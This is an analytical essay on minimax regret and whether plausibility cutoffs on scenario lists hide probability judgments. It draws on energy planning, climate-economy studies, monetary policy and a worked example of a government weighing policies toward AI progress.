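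The operator did not give the scenarios probabilities. Anderson and Zachary explain that the scenarios reflect different ways in which Britain might reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Scenario writers call this backcasting, because they start with a goal and work backwards to find routes to it. In the 2020 set, three of the four scenarios reached the goal and one missed it. The set therefore left out many ways of missing the target, although nobody had claimed that they were impossible or even unlikely. Backcasting is a sensible way to find out what a policy requires, but minimax regret protects planners only against the scenarios in their set. A set built around the government's success gives them limited protection if its policy fails.

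Treating these futures as scenarios is also a problem because, as Anderson and Zachary point out, some planning decisions make the outcomes that favour them more likely. A new line from Scotland makes Scottish wind farms more profitable, so more companies may build them. The planner then partly controls the amount of wind power, and comparing the options across a fixed set of scenarios misses this.

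Ofgem, the energy regulator, commissioned a 2020 report on decision-making from Chris Dent and colleagues. According to Anderson and Zachary, the report recommended building the analysis around a few core scenarios. Anderson and Zachary show how planners could add extreme scenarios to these. The planners would judge each extreme scenario to be less likely than the core scenario it belongs to, and the credal set would contain every distribution consistent with this ranking.

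In the AI example, suppose the panel treats C as an extreme version of B and agrees only that C is no more likely than B. The probability of C then can't exceed 50 per cent. Moderate's highest expected regret is now 10, when B and C are equally likely, while Heavy's is still 12, when A is certain, so the rule selects Moderate. The panel has kept C on the list and given no scenario a probability, but its ranking has changed the decision, just as deleting C would have. The ranking is a claim about likelihood, though a much weaker one than a numerical probability.

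The National Energy System Operator, a public body, took over the planning in October 2024. That year's edition of the Future Energy Scenarios contained three pathways to net zero and one "counterfactual" that misses it, so the set still privileged that target. The operator is replacing the annual assessment with a longer-term national plan, in which it will weigh costs alongside effects on the environment and local communities.

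### Publication as a screen

In July 2026 the climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* used peer review as its screen, which does not require experts to meet. Its researchers combined parts of climate-economy models from peer-reviewed work in every possible way. Five socioeconomic scenarios, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the economic damage from warming gave 100 structures. The researchers calculated the best path of emission cuts for each structure, then tested each of these policies in all 100 structures.

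The minimax regret policy cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. Peak warming under it ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C across the structures and averages 2.2°C. About 80 per cent of the candidate policies reach zero only after 2050, and 30 per cent only after 2100. Fast cuts rank well because emitting too much causes far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes less. The highest regrets come from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an effect that only one of the five damage estimates includes.

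The researchers chose published model components that fit their framework with little modification and, where possible, came with uncertainty estimates. They excluded nothing for being unlikely, but they left out climate tipping points, and they took both versions of the cost of cutting emissions from the same earlier model because few others could be incorporated. Peer reviewers judge whether a model is worth publishing, which is different from judging whether it is likely to be right. A possibility that economists find hard to model may never appear in a journal, and requiring publication then excludes it as completely as if an expert panel had called it absurd.

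The researchers did not accept every published result, however. In the damage estimate that affects growth, cold countries benefit from warming, and countries such as Mongolia and Finland could gain thousands of times their original national income by the twenty-second century. The researchers considered this unreasonable and capped the benefit at 500 per cent. They also limited how quickly emissions could fall, because the model's cost estimates can produce faster cuts than other researchers consider possible. In both cases, they applied ordinary plausibility judgments inside models that had already passed the screen.

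Probabilities also remain inside each structure. Before calculating regret, the researchers averaged over uncertain quantities, such as how strongly temperature responds to emissions, using published distributions. Minimax regret applies only to the choice among the 100 structures, so an extreme value of one of these quantities can affect the result only through an average.

The screen also determined the options, since every candidate policy was the best one for some published structure, and this may matter for the study's comparison with ordinary averaging. When the researchers gave all 100 structures equal probability and searched freely for the best policy, the one they found reached zero emissions nearly 30 years later than the minimax regret policy. The candidate with the lowest average regret reached zero in 2050. But with equal weights, average regret and average welfare rank any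 given list of policies identically, for the reason Anderson and Zachary give about expected regret and expected loss. The difference between these two dates must therefore come from the different sets of policies searched or from the numerical search itself, not from an aversion to regret.

One of the five socioeconomic scenarios is SSP5 without new climate policy, the basis of SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues had declared those emissions implausible three months earlier, but a fifth of the structures in the July study start from them. The study describes its recommended policy as a precaution against a particularly high-emissions scenario combined with high damages. It tests a higher discount rate and a different way of ranking regrets, but does not repeat the ranking without SSP5.

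## The argument that every cutoff is a probability judgment

Anyone who removed SSP5 from the July study would have to justify doing so, probably by saying that emissions are very unlikely to rise that far. Critics of minimax regret argue that every defence of a plausibility cutoff is ultimately a probability judgment like this one. Their argument has four steps.

1. The option that minimax regret selects depends on which scenarios are on the list.
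2. An analyst who leaves a scenario off the list needs a reason.
3. The only reason that could justify ignoring a large regret is that the scenario is unlikely enough.
4. An analyst who can justify leaving out such a scenario has therefore judged its probability.

Nobody seriously disputes that the list of scenarios matters. Anderson and Zachary describe a planner choosing among three projects with five scenarios on the list. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses none of them. Deleting any one scenario changes that choice, and each deletion gives a different result: only the second project, only the third, the first and second, the first and third, or all three. Many lists are less sensitive to deletions, because the choice of a single quantity usually depends on at most two scenarios.

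Analysts often leave out scenarios because nobody thought of them. In those cases they have made no probability judgment, but they also can't defend the omission. The argument applies to analysts who know about a scenario and have to explain why they left it out.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that only low probability can justify ignoring a large regret. In *The Scenario Culture*, Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) recommend that scenarios be plausible, distinctive, consistent, relevant and challenging. An adviser who wants to delete C could argue that it fails one of these criteria. If C isn't distinctive, the adviser can delete it because a near-duplicate stays on the list, but then the large regret stays too. C can't be irrelevant, because its large regret matters to the choice. If C is inconsistent, the adviser can usually repair it. C also challenges conventional expectations.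 That leaves plausibility, which critics say can only mean probability here.

### Two versions of the conclusion

The strong claim is that every cutoff is equivalent to some assignment of probabilities. On this view, an analyst who shortens the list of scenarios and applies minimax regret is minimising expected loss without stating the probabilities. The weak claim is that nobody can defend a cutoff without some judgment of likelihood, which may be very rough.

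If the strong claim is true, refusing to state probabilities gains the analyst nothing and prevents others from checking them. If only the weak claim is true, the analyst may have to defend just one statement, such as "C is less likely than not", and can stay silent about how likely A and B are.

### The break-even probability of C

The AI example shows what that one statement would have to be. Let p be the probability of C, and let q be A's share of the remaining probability, so that A has a probability of q(1 − p) and B has (1 − q)(1 − p). The expected losses of the two leading options are

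Heavy: 10p + (1 − p)(10 + 2q)

Moderate: 30p + (1 − p)(2 + q).

Heavy's is lower when 20p is greater than (1 − p)(8 + q), which rearranges to

p > (8 + q)/(28 + q).

The break-even probability is 8/28, or 28.6 per cent, if all the remaining probability belongs to B (q = 0), and 9/29, or 31.0 per cent, if it all belongs to A (q = 1). Every other division gives a figure in between. Light doesn't affect this, because Heavy overtakes Light at a lower probability of C, at most 19.4 per cent.

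With C on the list, minimax regret therefore selects the same option as someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 30 per cent. Without C, it selects Moderate, as would someone who puts the chance below 30 per cent. The second match is looser, because Light can have the lowest expected loss if C's probability is under 9 per cent and slow progress is much more likely than fast, manageable progress.

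An adviser who puts C at 5 per cent therefore faces an awkward choice. Few people would call a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe implausible, so the adviser may feel obliged to keep C on the list. The rule then recommends Heavy, as if C were six times as likely as the adviser thinks. To get the recommendation that fits a 5 per cent chance, the adviser has to call C implausible and delete it.

The break-even probability also depends on the stakes. If every loss in C were ten times as large, the break-even probability would fall to between 3.8 and 4.3 per cent, and the same adviser would be right to keep C. So "implausible" would have to mean "below about 30 per cent" in one decision and "below about 4 per cent" in the other. An analyst who chooses the list of scenarios before looking at the losses could get both decisions right only by luck.

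Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that a handful of scenarios rarely covers everything that could happen, which leaves any probabilities put on them ill-defined. The government could find itself in a future that is none of A, B and C. The break-even calculation still works if we state it as a ratio. Heavy has a lower expected loss than Moderate when C is more than 0.40 to 0.45 times as likely as A and B together. This assumes that the futures missing from the list don't favour either option on balance, which is itself a guess about scenarios nobody has described.

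### Asking whether anyone believes the prior

Critics often work backwards from a cautious choice to the probabilities that would justify it, and ask whether anyone believes them. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this test in 1952, when Wald's minimax methods were new. He accepts a minimax solution when "the least favorable initial distribution is reasonable according to your body of beliefs" and rejects it otherwise (quoted in Hansen and Sargent 2019, *Structured Uncertainty and Model Misspecification*).

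The "initial distribution" is a prior. The least favourable prior is the probability distribution under which the decision maker's lowest achievable expected loss is as high as possible. In the AI example, this prior gives A a probability of 69 per cent, C 31 per cent and B zero. Moderate and Heavy then both have an expected loss of 11.4, and Light has 18.6. Under any other probabilities, the government could achieve a lower expected loss. The same prior is also least favourable for expected regret.

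To accept Heavy under Good's test, an adviser must therefore find a 31 per cent chance of catastrophe believable. An adviser who puts the probability of C at 5 per cent would reject Heavy. Giving B zero probability looks strange but makes little difference, since moving all of A's probability to B would only lower the break-even point to 28.6 per cent.

Without C, the least favourable prior gives A a probability of 4/7 and B 3/7. An adviser who puts C at 5 per cent doesn't believe this prior either, because it gives C zero probability. Read literally, Good's test would make this adviser reject Moderate too. Yet if A and B keep the ratio of four to three, Moderate has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of C is below 30 per cent. Good's test is therefore too strict when it rejects a choice, because the adviser's own probabilities may justify the choice even if the least favourable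 prior is unbelievable.

Good's test depends on the minimax theorem. Hansen and Sargent explain that where the theorem applies, the cautious choice is also the best choice for somebody who believes the worst-case prior, so there is a definite prior to examine. The theorem doesn't always apply. If a decision maker has enlarged the set of distributions to keep plans consistent over time, the worst case may be one of the added distributions, which the decision maker never thought possible. The test then fails because there is nothing to compare with anyone's beliefs.

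Hansen and Sargent have also applied the test to their own work. In *Prices of Macroeconomic Uncertainties with Tenuous Beliefs* (2017), they model an investor who worries about being wrong about economic growth. In the investor's worst-case model, slumps last longer and booms fade sooner than expected. They assess this model's plausibility by how hard it would be to distinguish from the baseline model with the available data. This is a useful check, but Good asked about a person's whole body of beliefs, and an investor may find a model absurd even if it is hard to reject with the data.

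### Sims on shortcuts

Christopher Sims made a similar proposal to central bankers in 2001. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, he described worst-case methods as shortcuts for constructing a prior. People who make decisions without stating a prior may never notice that their procedure implies beliefs they would firmly reject if they saw them. A worst-case calculation can help by producing a prior they hadn't considered. They should compare it with their actual beliefs and discard it if it makes no sense. Sims would let a hurried decision maker use the result directly if it "does not look too outrageous", but he would not recommend that policymakers give up probabilities on principle.

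One of his reasons is that people who judge each choice by its worst expected result can accept a series of deals that is certain to lose them money. Suppose a government thinks the chance of C lies between 20 and 60 per cent. It owns one ticket that pays £100 if C happens and another that pays £100 if C doesn't happen. At worst, the first ticket is worth £20 on average and the second £40. If the government considers each ticket separately, it will sell them for £21 and £41, receiving £62 for a pair that would have paid £100 whatever happened. It can avoid the loss by considering both tickets together, but officials who make decisions in different years or departments may not be able to do that.

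Sims was equally worried about what these calculations leave out. He thought the more likely danger in macroeconomics was searching for the worst case among "narrow, technically convenient, uncontroversial" departures from a central model. The recommended policy then stays close to the one the central model supports, and calling it "robust" discourages people from looking further. All three studies of monetary policy he examined ignored the lower limit on interest rates and the effect of government budgets on prices. Sims thought an economy might slide into a deflation that its central bank could not stop, but was unsure how great the danger was in the United States. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years. Uncontrollable deflation never came, but the lower limit on rates became a central problem of monetary policy.

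He suggested that economists hesitate to put probabilities on questions in public dispute, and tend to make dogmatic assumptions about them instead. This counts against the usual defence of minimax regret, which is that planners can avoid probabilities where people disagree. If they also leave the disputed scenario off the list, the rule treats it exactly as if its probability were zero.

### A choice that no probabilities support

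Anderson and Zachary show that there may be no prior to recover, although Good and Sims both assume there is one. In their counterexample, a planner has three options, x, y and z, and three scenarios.

| Cost | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest cost in every scenario is zero, so the costs are also the regrets. The largest regret is 4 for x and 5 for each of the others, so minimax regret selects x.

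No probabilities make x the cheapest option on average. The average cost of x is no higher than that of z only if scenario 1 has a probability of at least 75 per cent, since z is expensive only in that scenario. But if scenario 1 is that likely, y costs at most 1.25 on average and x costs at least 3.75. A planner who chose x therefore could not have been minimising expected cost under any beliefs, stated or hidden, so the strong claim is false as a general statement about minimax regret.

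The counterexample depends on the planner having to choose a single option. Tossing a coin between y and z gives average costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than x's in all three scenarios. A planner who could toss the coin, or build half of each, would have no reason to choose x. Anderson and Zachary cite a theorem by Alexander Shapiro and Anton Kleywegt showing that when the options form a continuous range and the cost curves are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), there is always a set of probabilities under which the minimax choice also has the lowest expected cost. The strong claim is wrong about choices between a few indivisible projects, but partly right about choices of quantity, such as how high to build a sea wall.

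### Irrelevant options and hidden probabilities

Another of Anderson and Zachary's theorems may seem to support the strong claim. It concerns any rule that ranks at least three options by a continuous formula based only on their regrets, where a higher regret never improves an option's rank. If changing a third option also never affects how the rule ranks two others, then the rule must minimise expected cost under some set of probabilities.

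The proof uses the fact that regret is measured from the best option. Suppose a third option, already the best in scenario A, improves there by 10 points. The other two options' regrets in A both rise by 10, although those options haven't changed. A rule that ignores irrelevant options must rank the two as before. The same holds for increases of any size in any scenario, so the ranking can depend only on the differences between the two options' regrets. Anderson and Zachary show that a formula that ranks options this way must be a weighted sum of their regrets. The weights can't be negative, and once scaled to add up to 1 they have the form of probabilities. Expected regret and expected cost rank options identically, which completes the proof.

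This theorem doesn't apply to minimax regret, because the rule doesn't ignore irrelevant options. When someone proposed subsidising faster AI development, the recommendation switched from Heavy to Moderate, even though the rule would never select the subsidy. On the strong claim, the government had put the probability of C above about 30 per cent before the proposal and below it afterwards, despite learning nothing about C in between. Minimax regret can also rank three options in a circle when a planner compares them two at a time, preferring y to x, z to y and x to z. Ranking by expected cost can't produce a circle, because each option has a single expected cost and one of the three must be the lowest.

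The theorem means that users of regret can have a rule that others can't manipulate by proposing options they don't want, but only if the rule contains probabilities.

### Probabilities recovered from a British decision

Even where matching probabilities exist, we may learn little from them about what the planner believes. In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) recovered them for a decision by Britain's electricity system operator. In 2015 the operator used minimax regret with 19 scenarios to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Each megawatt of capacity cost £49,000 a year, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand counted as a loss of £17,000.

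Two minor scenarios, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. At that level, an extra megawatt would waste money if demand was low and save money if the winter was cold. Zachary found that assigning a probability of 0.68 to low demand, 0.32 to the cold winter and zero to the other 17 scenarios makes the two effects cancel out and gives the same 47.8 gigawatts.

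Infinitely many other sets of probabilities also give the operator's answer. The 19 probabilities must sum to one and produce that answer, which leaves an analyst 17 free choices. Equal probabilities for the five main scenarios give 47.7 gigawatts, and equal probabilities for all 19 give 48.0. Nobody could tell from the recommendation which of these sets the operator believed, or whether it believed any of them.

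The figure of 0.32 also has a source that has nothing to do with evidence about cold winters. Zachary derives a formula for problems like this one, in which the risk of a shortage falls exponentially as capacity rises. Let r be the number of times larger the expected shortage is in the severest scenario than in the mildest, at the same capacity. If those two share all the probability, the weight on the severest that reproduces the minimax regret answer is

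1/ln(r) − 1/(r − 1).

| Shortage in the severest scenario, relative to the mildest | Implied probability of the severest scenario |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 32% |
| 100 times | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 14% |
| 1 million times | 7% |

The implied probability depends only on how bad the most severe scenario is. A planner who replaces a cold winter with something a hundred thousand times worse will act as if that disaster had a 7 per cent chance, whatever the records show. It would be unfair to call this the planner's opinion, but a planner who sees the figure may well decide that the scenario shouldn't be on the list. Good and Sims intended the implied probability to be used this way. Zachary recommends the same use more cautiously, suggesting that implied probabilities help in assessing whether a scenario is reasonable enough to include.

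### The worst case is at the edge

The weak claim doesn't need a matching set of probabilities. It needs only the fact that somebody has to defend the line, and the line matters most when the worst case lies on it. Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, illustrates this with a central bank that wants to keep inflation steady. Inflation in the next period is γ times inflation now, plus α times the output gap (how far the economy's output is above or below its normal level), plus a random shock. The bank answers each point of inflation by pushing output f points below normal. A fraction γ − αf of today's inflation then carries over into the next period, and the variance of inflation is

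σ²/(1 − (γ − αf)²),

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. The bank doesn't know α or γ, only that α lies between α₁ and α₂ and γ between γ₁ and γ₂. Two combinations can be the worst. With the highest γ and the lowest α, inflation is stubborn and the bank's response has little effect on it. With the lowest γ and the highest α, the response is so powerful that it overshoots. The bank does best to make these two equally bad, which gives

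f = (γ₁ + γ₂)/(α₁ + α₂).

Suppose that α lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.0. Then f is 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the bank raises the upper limit on γ to 1.2, f becomes 1.7/2, or 0.85. The change matters because a γ above 1 means that inflation would keep growing if the bank did nothing. Whether the bank considers that possible affects how hard it fights inflation today. Its views about the values between the limits have no effect, since only the four limits appear in the formula.

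Svensson's example minimises the largest loss, but minimax regret gives the same answer. A bank that knew α and γ could set f to γ/α, leaving only the random shocks, which have variance σ². Regret is therefore the loss minus the same σ² in every model. Svensson shows that if the bank also cares enough about keeping output steady, the worst case is always the stubborn one, which is still a corner of the assumed set.

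Economists had recommended these methods because they seemed to need fewer prior assumptions than a full set of probabilities. Svensson replies that the assumptions have moved into the limits of the set, where they are crucial. Because the worst model lies at the edge of the set, the answer depends on where the set ends, and a bank can't be vague about that. The same is true of the entropy balls that Hansen and Sargent search, where the worst-case distributions usually lie on the surface.

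This supports the weak claim but doesn't prove it. Somebody has to choose between 1.0 and 1.2, and the obvious way to argue about it is to ask whether inflation that feeds on itself is at all likely in the country concerned. Anderson and Zachary report what seems to be a similar concern about electricity in Britain, where in 2021 a government-appointed panel of technical experts expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

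### The same charge against a neighbouring method

Philosophers have raised a related objection to robust satisficing, the policy of choosing an option that does well enough across a wide range of plausible futures. Analysts who use RAND's robust decision making often recommend this policy. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether it seems sensible only because people tacitly rely on probabilities. They cite a 1972 article by Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta, who measured the robustness of a first step by the share of acceptable outcomes that it leaves achievable. Rosenhead and colleagues pointed out that using this measure is equivalent to treating all the outcomes as equally probable and scoring each one as 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't.

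Minimax regret is less vulnerable to this argument than counting the futures in which a policy succeeds is. A planner who counts successes has to defend both the list of futures and the decision to count each one once. Duplicate entries don't affect minimax regret, so a planner who uses it has to defend only the list.

Even that can be hard, as an exchange under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* shows. The post recommends RAND-style methods. A reader objected that minimising regret focuses fanatically on the worst case. An analyst could exclude "the most unlikely worst cases" and minimise "plausible future regret" instead, but the reader thought that this would also be arbitrary, and added, "I don't know how you would want to assess 'plausibility'."

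The post's author conceded that the objection was justified and agreed that "hyper-unrealistic worst cases" would be counterproductive. The author mentioned research on how to select scenarios, the climate pathways that experts construct by hand, and the possibility of letting the people affected help decide. Involving more people may well produce a better list that more of them accept. But they will also have to decide whether C is hyper-unrealistic, and the author didn't say how they could do that without asking how likely C is.

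## Replies: cutoffs that need no probabilities, or only weak ones

Defenders of plausibility cutoffs answer this argument in several ways. Some deny that critics are entitled to call any scenario unlikely. Others look for reasons besides likelihood to exclude scenarios. Still others accept that they need probability judgments, but keep them weak or postpone them until the end of the analysis.

### Whether anyone can call the worst case unlikely

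Svensson objected that unlikely models can determine a worst-case policy, and Barlevy replied that nobody can call a model unlikely without probabilities. A critic could appeal to common experience instead. People who have lost something rarely search every wrong place before the right one, so a hiker might ignore the possibility of guessing wrong at every turn without giving it an exact probability. Barlevy finds such intuitions unreliable. The popularity of Murphy's law, which says that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, suggests that many people find long runs of bad luck familiar. A good past record also can't disprove someone's fear that this time will be different.

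The hiker example also gives Barlevy a reply to Sims, who wanted planners to recover the probabilities that would justify a cautious choice and ask whether they believe them. No distribution over the direction of the road makes Isbell's route the shortest on average, so a hiker who takes it has no such probabilities to recover. Sims also objected that worst-case planners can accept a series of deals that is certain to lose them money. Barlevy treats this as a matter of taste, arguing that if policymakers understand the danger and still prefer the worst-case rule, economists can't show that they are irrational.

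This defence applies equally to every scenario. If nobody can call C unlikely without a distribution, nobody can call a catastrophe a thousand times worse unlikely either. The defender can still exclude scenarios that contradict known facts, as the hiker excludes roads two miles away, but can't exclude scenarios for being far-fetched, which was the purpose of the cutoff.

Probability judgments can also fall between an exact distribution and total ignorance. An adviser who can't choose between 2 and 20 per cent for C may still be confident that it is below 50 per cent, and a credal set can express that. Barlevy's argument works against a critic who claims to know the probability of the worst case, but not against one who makes only a rough claim. A defender who wants to drop far-fetched scenarios has to make rough claims too.

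### Excluding only what knowledge rules out

A better defence, suggested by the hiker's list of roads, is to exclude a scenario only when it conflicts with what the planner knows. Manski (2026) describes a systematic way of doing this in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. Economists call a quantity partially identified when data and assumptions narrow it to a range rather than an exact value. Manski uses that range as the scenario set and often applies minimax regret over it.

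Missing data give the simplest example. Suppose the government asks a large random sample of AI companies whether they had a serious security breach last year. Eighty per cent answer, and 10 per cent of those report a breach. If x is the unknown breach rate among the companies that didn't answer, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between 8 and 28 per cent. The width of this range is the share of companies that didn't answer, so a larger sample with the same response rate wouldn't narrow it, though further assumptions would.

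| Assumption about the companies that didn't answer | Overall breach rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8–28% |
| Their rate is at least as high as the others' | 10–28% |
| Their rate is at least as high, but no more than three times as high | 10–14% |
| Their rate is the same | 10% |

Researchers often make the last assumption, which they call "missing at random". Manski thinks it is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. Here, a company that had suffered a breach would have an obvious reason not to reply. He sums up the trade-off in his "Law of Decreasing Credibility": stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

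A planner who accepts the first row can delete every scenario in which 40 per cent of the companies had a breach. The planner must trust the sample and the companies' honesty, but needs no opinion about how likely a 40 per cent rate was. This is a counterexample to the critics' claim that only a low probability can justify ignoring a scenario. The range is also practical, because advisers who disagree about the silent companies can all accept it.

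Most decisions need more than the first row, and then the choice of assumptions can determine the policy. In another of Manski's examples, records from three doctors put the survival rate under a treatment at 40–70 per cent, 20–60 per cent and 50–100 per cent. If the three groups of patients would respond equally well, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 per cent. Suppose a new drug has a survival rate between 40 and 80 per cent. Survival under the old treatment could be up to 30 percentage points lower than under the drug (80 − 50), while switching could lower survival by at most 20 points (60 − 40), so the drug is the minimax-regret choice. But a planner who doubts that the groups are alike has only the range of 50–100 per cent for the third doctor's patients. Switching could lower their survival by up to 60 points (100 − 40), so the minimax-regret choice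 for them is the old treatment.

Everything then depends on whether it is credible that the groups are alike. Manski doesn't define credibility, and points out that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". The Council on Environmental Quality had no better answer in 1986 when people asked it to drop the word from its rule. Manski describes credibility as subjective belief in the truth of an assumption, and thinks it comes in degrees. Critics can fairly reply that a planner who accepts an assumption because it is believable enough is using something very like a probability threshold. Manski answers that the scenario set is subjective but not arbitrary, because theory and data give it a partly objective basis. That is true of the survival rates, but theory and data don't determine how much credibility is enough.

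This method can do little to rule out C. When an outcome has no upper or lower limit and some of the data on it are missing, the available data alone put no limits on its average. For a transition to advanced AI, all the outcome data are missing. A government that excluded only what it knew to be false would keep C, along with many worse scenarios.

### Climate models and discount rates

Climate policy is a middle case, with plenty of data but no agreed model. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has found a reliable way to rank them. Researchers usually average the forecasts. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) instead treat each model as possibly correct and use minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

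A year later, in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) added uncertainty about the discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one. At 2 per cent a year, £100 of damage a century from now counts as about £14 today, and at 5 per cent as 76 pence. They found that minimax regret leads to a fairly low rate of 2 per cent. For most of the weights they tried on costs and damages, the resulting policy kept warming below 2°C relative to 1900–10.

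Neither boundary in this study came from knowledge of what is false. Comparisons of climate models usually include whichever teams choose to take part. Manski (2026) explains in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* that the researchers used an interval of discount rates covering those in the existing literature. An economist could therefore have widened the interval by publishing a defence of a more extreme rate, and minimax regret is often sensitive to the ends of an interval. Manski also notes that the researchers assumed a single path for emissions without new policies, and single formulas for the cost of cutting emissions and for the damage from warming, although all three are uncertain.

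The discount rate does show a gap in the critics' argument. It is partly an ethical choice about future generations, so someone who rejects a rate of 10 per cent because it makes the twenty-second century almost worthless isn't calling anything unlikely. Analysts can exclude value judgments without using probabilities, but they can't exclude C that way, because whether AI causes a catastrophe is a question of fact.

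### Futures that nobody has settled

In *What's the worst case?*, the philosopher Gregor Betz asks how forecasters can justify saying that something is possible, including the worst case. He sorts futures into three kinds without needing probabilities: those that forecasters have shown to be possible, because they are consistent with everything known; those they have shown to be impossible, because they contradict something known; and unsettled ones, which somebody has described but nobody has shown to be possible or impossible.

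The distinction matters because a single list of plausible scenarios doesn't show whether the analyst means "we know it could happen" or only "we can't rule it out." Suppose the government's advisers have shown that A and B are possible but haven't settled C. If they list only the futures shown to be possible, minimax regret selects Moderate. If they list everything not shown to be impossible, and C is the worst of these, it selects Heavy. Advisers who disagree about the policy then do so because they disagree about how to treat unsettled futures, and they can see that research on C would be worth funding.

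They still have to decide what to do until the research is finished. Leaving out all unsettled futures would repeat the Bureau of Land Management's reasoning about herbicides and cancer. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, lists neglecting relevant possibilities as a typical mistake in working with scenarios. But keeping all unsettled futures brings in every disaster that someone can describe and nobody can refute, and the policy then depends on who can imagine the worst one.

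Writers on the precautionary principle, which recommends acting against serious threats before the evidence is conclusive, have looked for a middle course. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that, although they disagree about much else, they all seem to accept that a threat must be a "realistic possibility". This is sensible, but it requires a test for what is realistic. Checking that each step on the way to C is possible isn't enough, because two things can each be possible without being possible together. For example, either of two firms might win a contract, but they can't both win it if only one firm will be hired. An adviser could instead ask whether C is likely enough to take seriously, but Betz warns against putting numbers on uncertainty without justification, and asking about likelihood would concede the critics' point that plausibility cutoffs rely on probability judgments.

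Even a perfect sorting of futures would not solve the original problem. Scientists know that a large asteroid could hit the Earth this century, so an impact would stay on the list, and minimax regret would still ignore how improbable it is.

### Saying only that one scenario is less likely than another

A planner who must judge likelihood can try to make the judgment very weak. The panel in the AI example did this using Anderson and Zachary's method, ranking C no higher than B in likelihood. That ranking was enough to change the choice from Heavy to Moderate.

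The ranking limits the weight of the worst case, because any probability given to C requires at least as much for B. An analyst therefore has to average Moderate's regret of 20 in C with its regret of 0 in B. In general, if a core scenario has a regret of r₀ and its extreme version has a larger regret of r₁, the pair can contribute at most (r₀ + r₁)/2. The panel doesn't need to be sure which core scenario C belongs to, because if it attached C to A, Moderate's worst figure would be 11.5, still just below Heavy's 12.

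This protection is limited. The government prefers Moderate only while Moderate's regret in C is below 24, because half of 24 equals Heavy's 12. If C were ten times as bad, Moderate's worst expected regret would be 100 and the government would switch to Heavy. Planners can add a stronger restriction, since Anderson and Zachary's method accepts any linear restriction on the probabilities. For example, "C is at most a tenth as likely as B" would limit C to a probability of 1/11. Moderate's worst expected regret with the original C would then fall to 3, which occurs when A is certain. With the tenfold catastrophe it would still be about 18, and the government would choose Heavy.

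Splitting a scenario can also change the choice a ranking leads to, even when nobody has learned anything new about AI. Suppose someone divides C into an accident and a deliberate attack, with the same losses, and the panel agrees that each is no more likely than B. B and the two versions of C can now have a probability of one third each, which gives Moderate a worst expected regret of 13.3 and makes Heavy the choice. The panel can prevent this by comparing B with all the versions of C together, but only if it notices the problem.

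For larger problems, the ranking makes minimax regret depend less on a few extreme scenarios. Anderson and Zachary prove that if the rankings stay within separate groups, at most n + 1 groups determine a decision about n continuous quantities. When a planner chooses one quantity, the answer still depends on at most two groups, but several scenarios in each can affect it. If Britain's system operator had ranked each minor scenario below a main one in 2015, neither of the two scenarios that determined its capacity recommendation could have had more than half the weight in its group. Anderson and Zachary consider this an attractive compromise.

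The method is a compromise because a ranking is a judgment of likelihood. One well-known definition, which Mogensen and Thorstad quote from an encyclopedia of operations research, describes deep uncertainty as including cases where people can list plausible alternatives "without being able to rank the alternatives in terms of perceived likelihood". By that standard, planners who are deeply uncertain about B and C can't rank them, so they can't use the method. On a looser definition, deep uncertainty only means that the parties can't agree on the probabilities, and they may still agree on a ranking. Two advisers who put C at 1 and 30 per cent may both think B more likely. But an adviser who expects fast AI progress to end badly will reject the ranking, and that is the adviser the others need to persuade.

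### Bringing in probabilities last

Robert Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making at RAND around 2000. The method postpones the probability judgment rather than weakening it. Analysts first find the conditions in which an option does badly, and only then ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change the choice. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

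Lempert still illustrates the method with a study that he and David Robalino published in 2000. They asked whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. Their model simulated many buyers of energy technology who learned about new products from one another. It had 30 uncertain inputs, too many to try in every combination, so a search program picked 1,611 varied combinations. With each of these, the model reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but its projections of emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

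Robalino and Lempert calculated the regret of each policy in every future. Two policies, a tax combined with subsidies and a tax alone, consistently did better than the others. They identified the five inputs that mattered most. One was the damage from climate change, and the other four concerned obstacles to the spread of new technology, such as buyers' fear of risk. They then drew a map with the probability of high damage on one axis and the probability of serious obstacles on the other. The combined policy was better wherever both probabilities were moderate or high, and the tax alone was better when both were low. Readers could use the map to see which policy their own beliefs favored, without first agreeing with anyone else.

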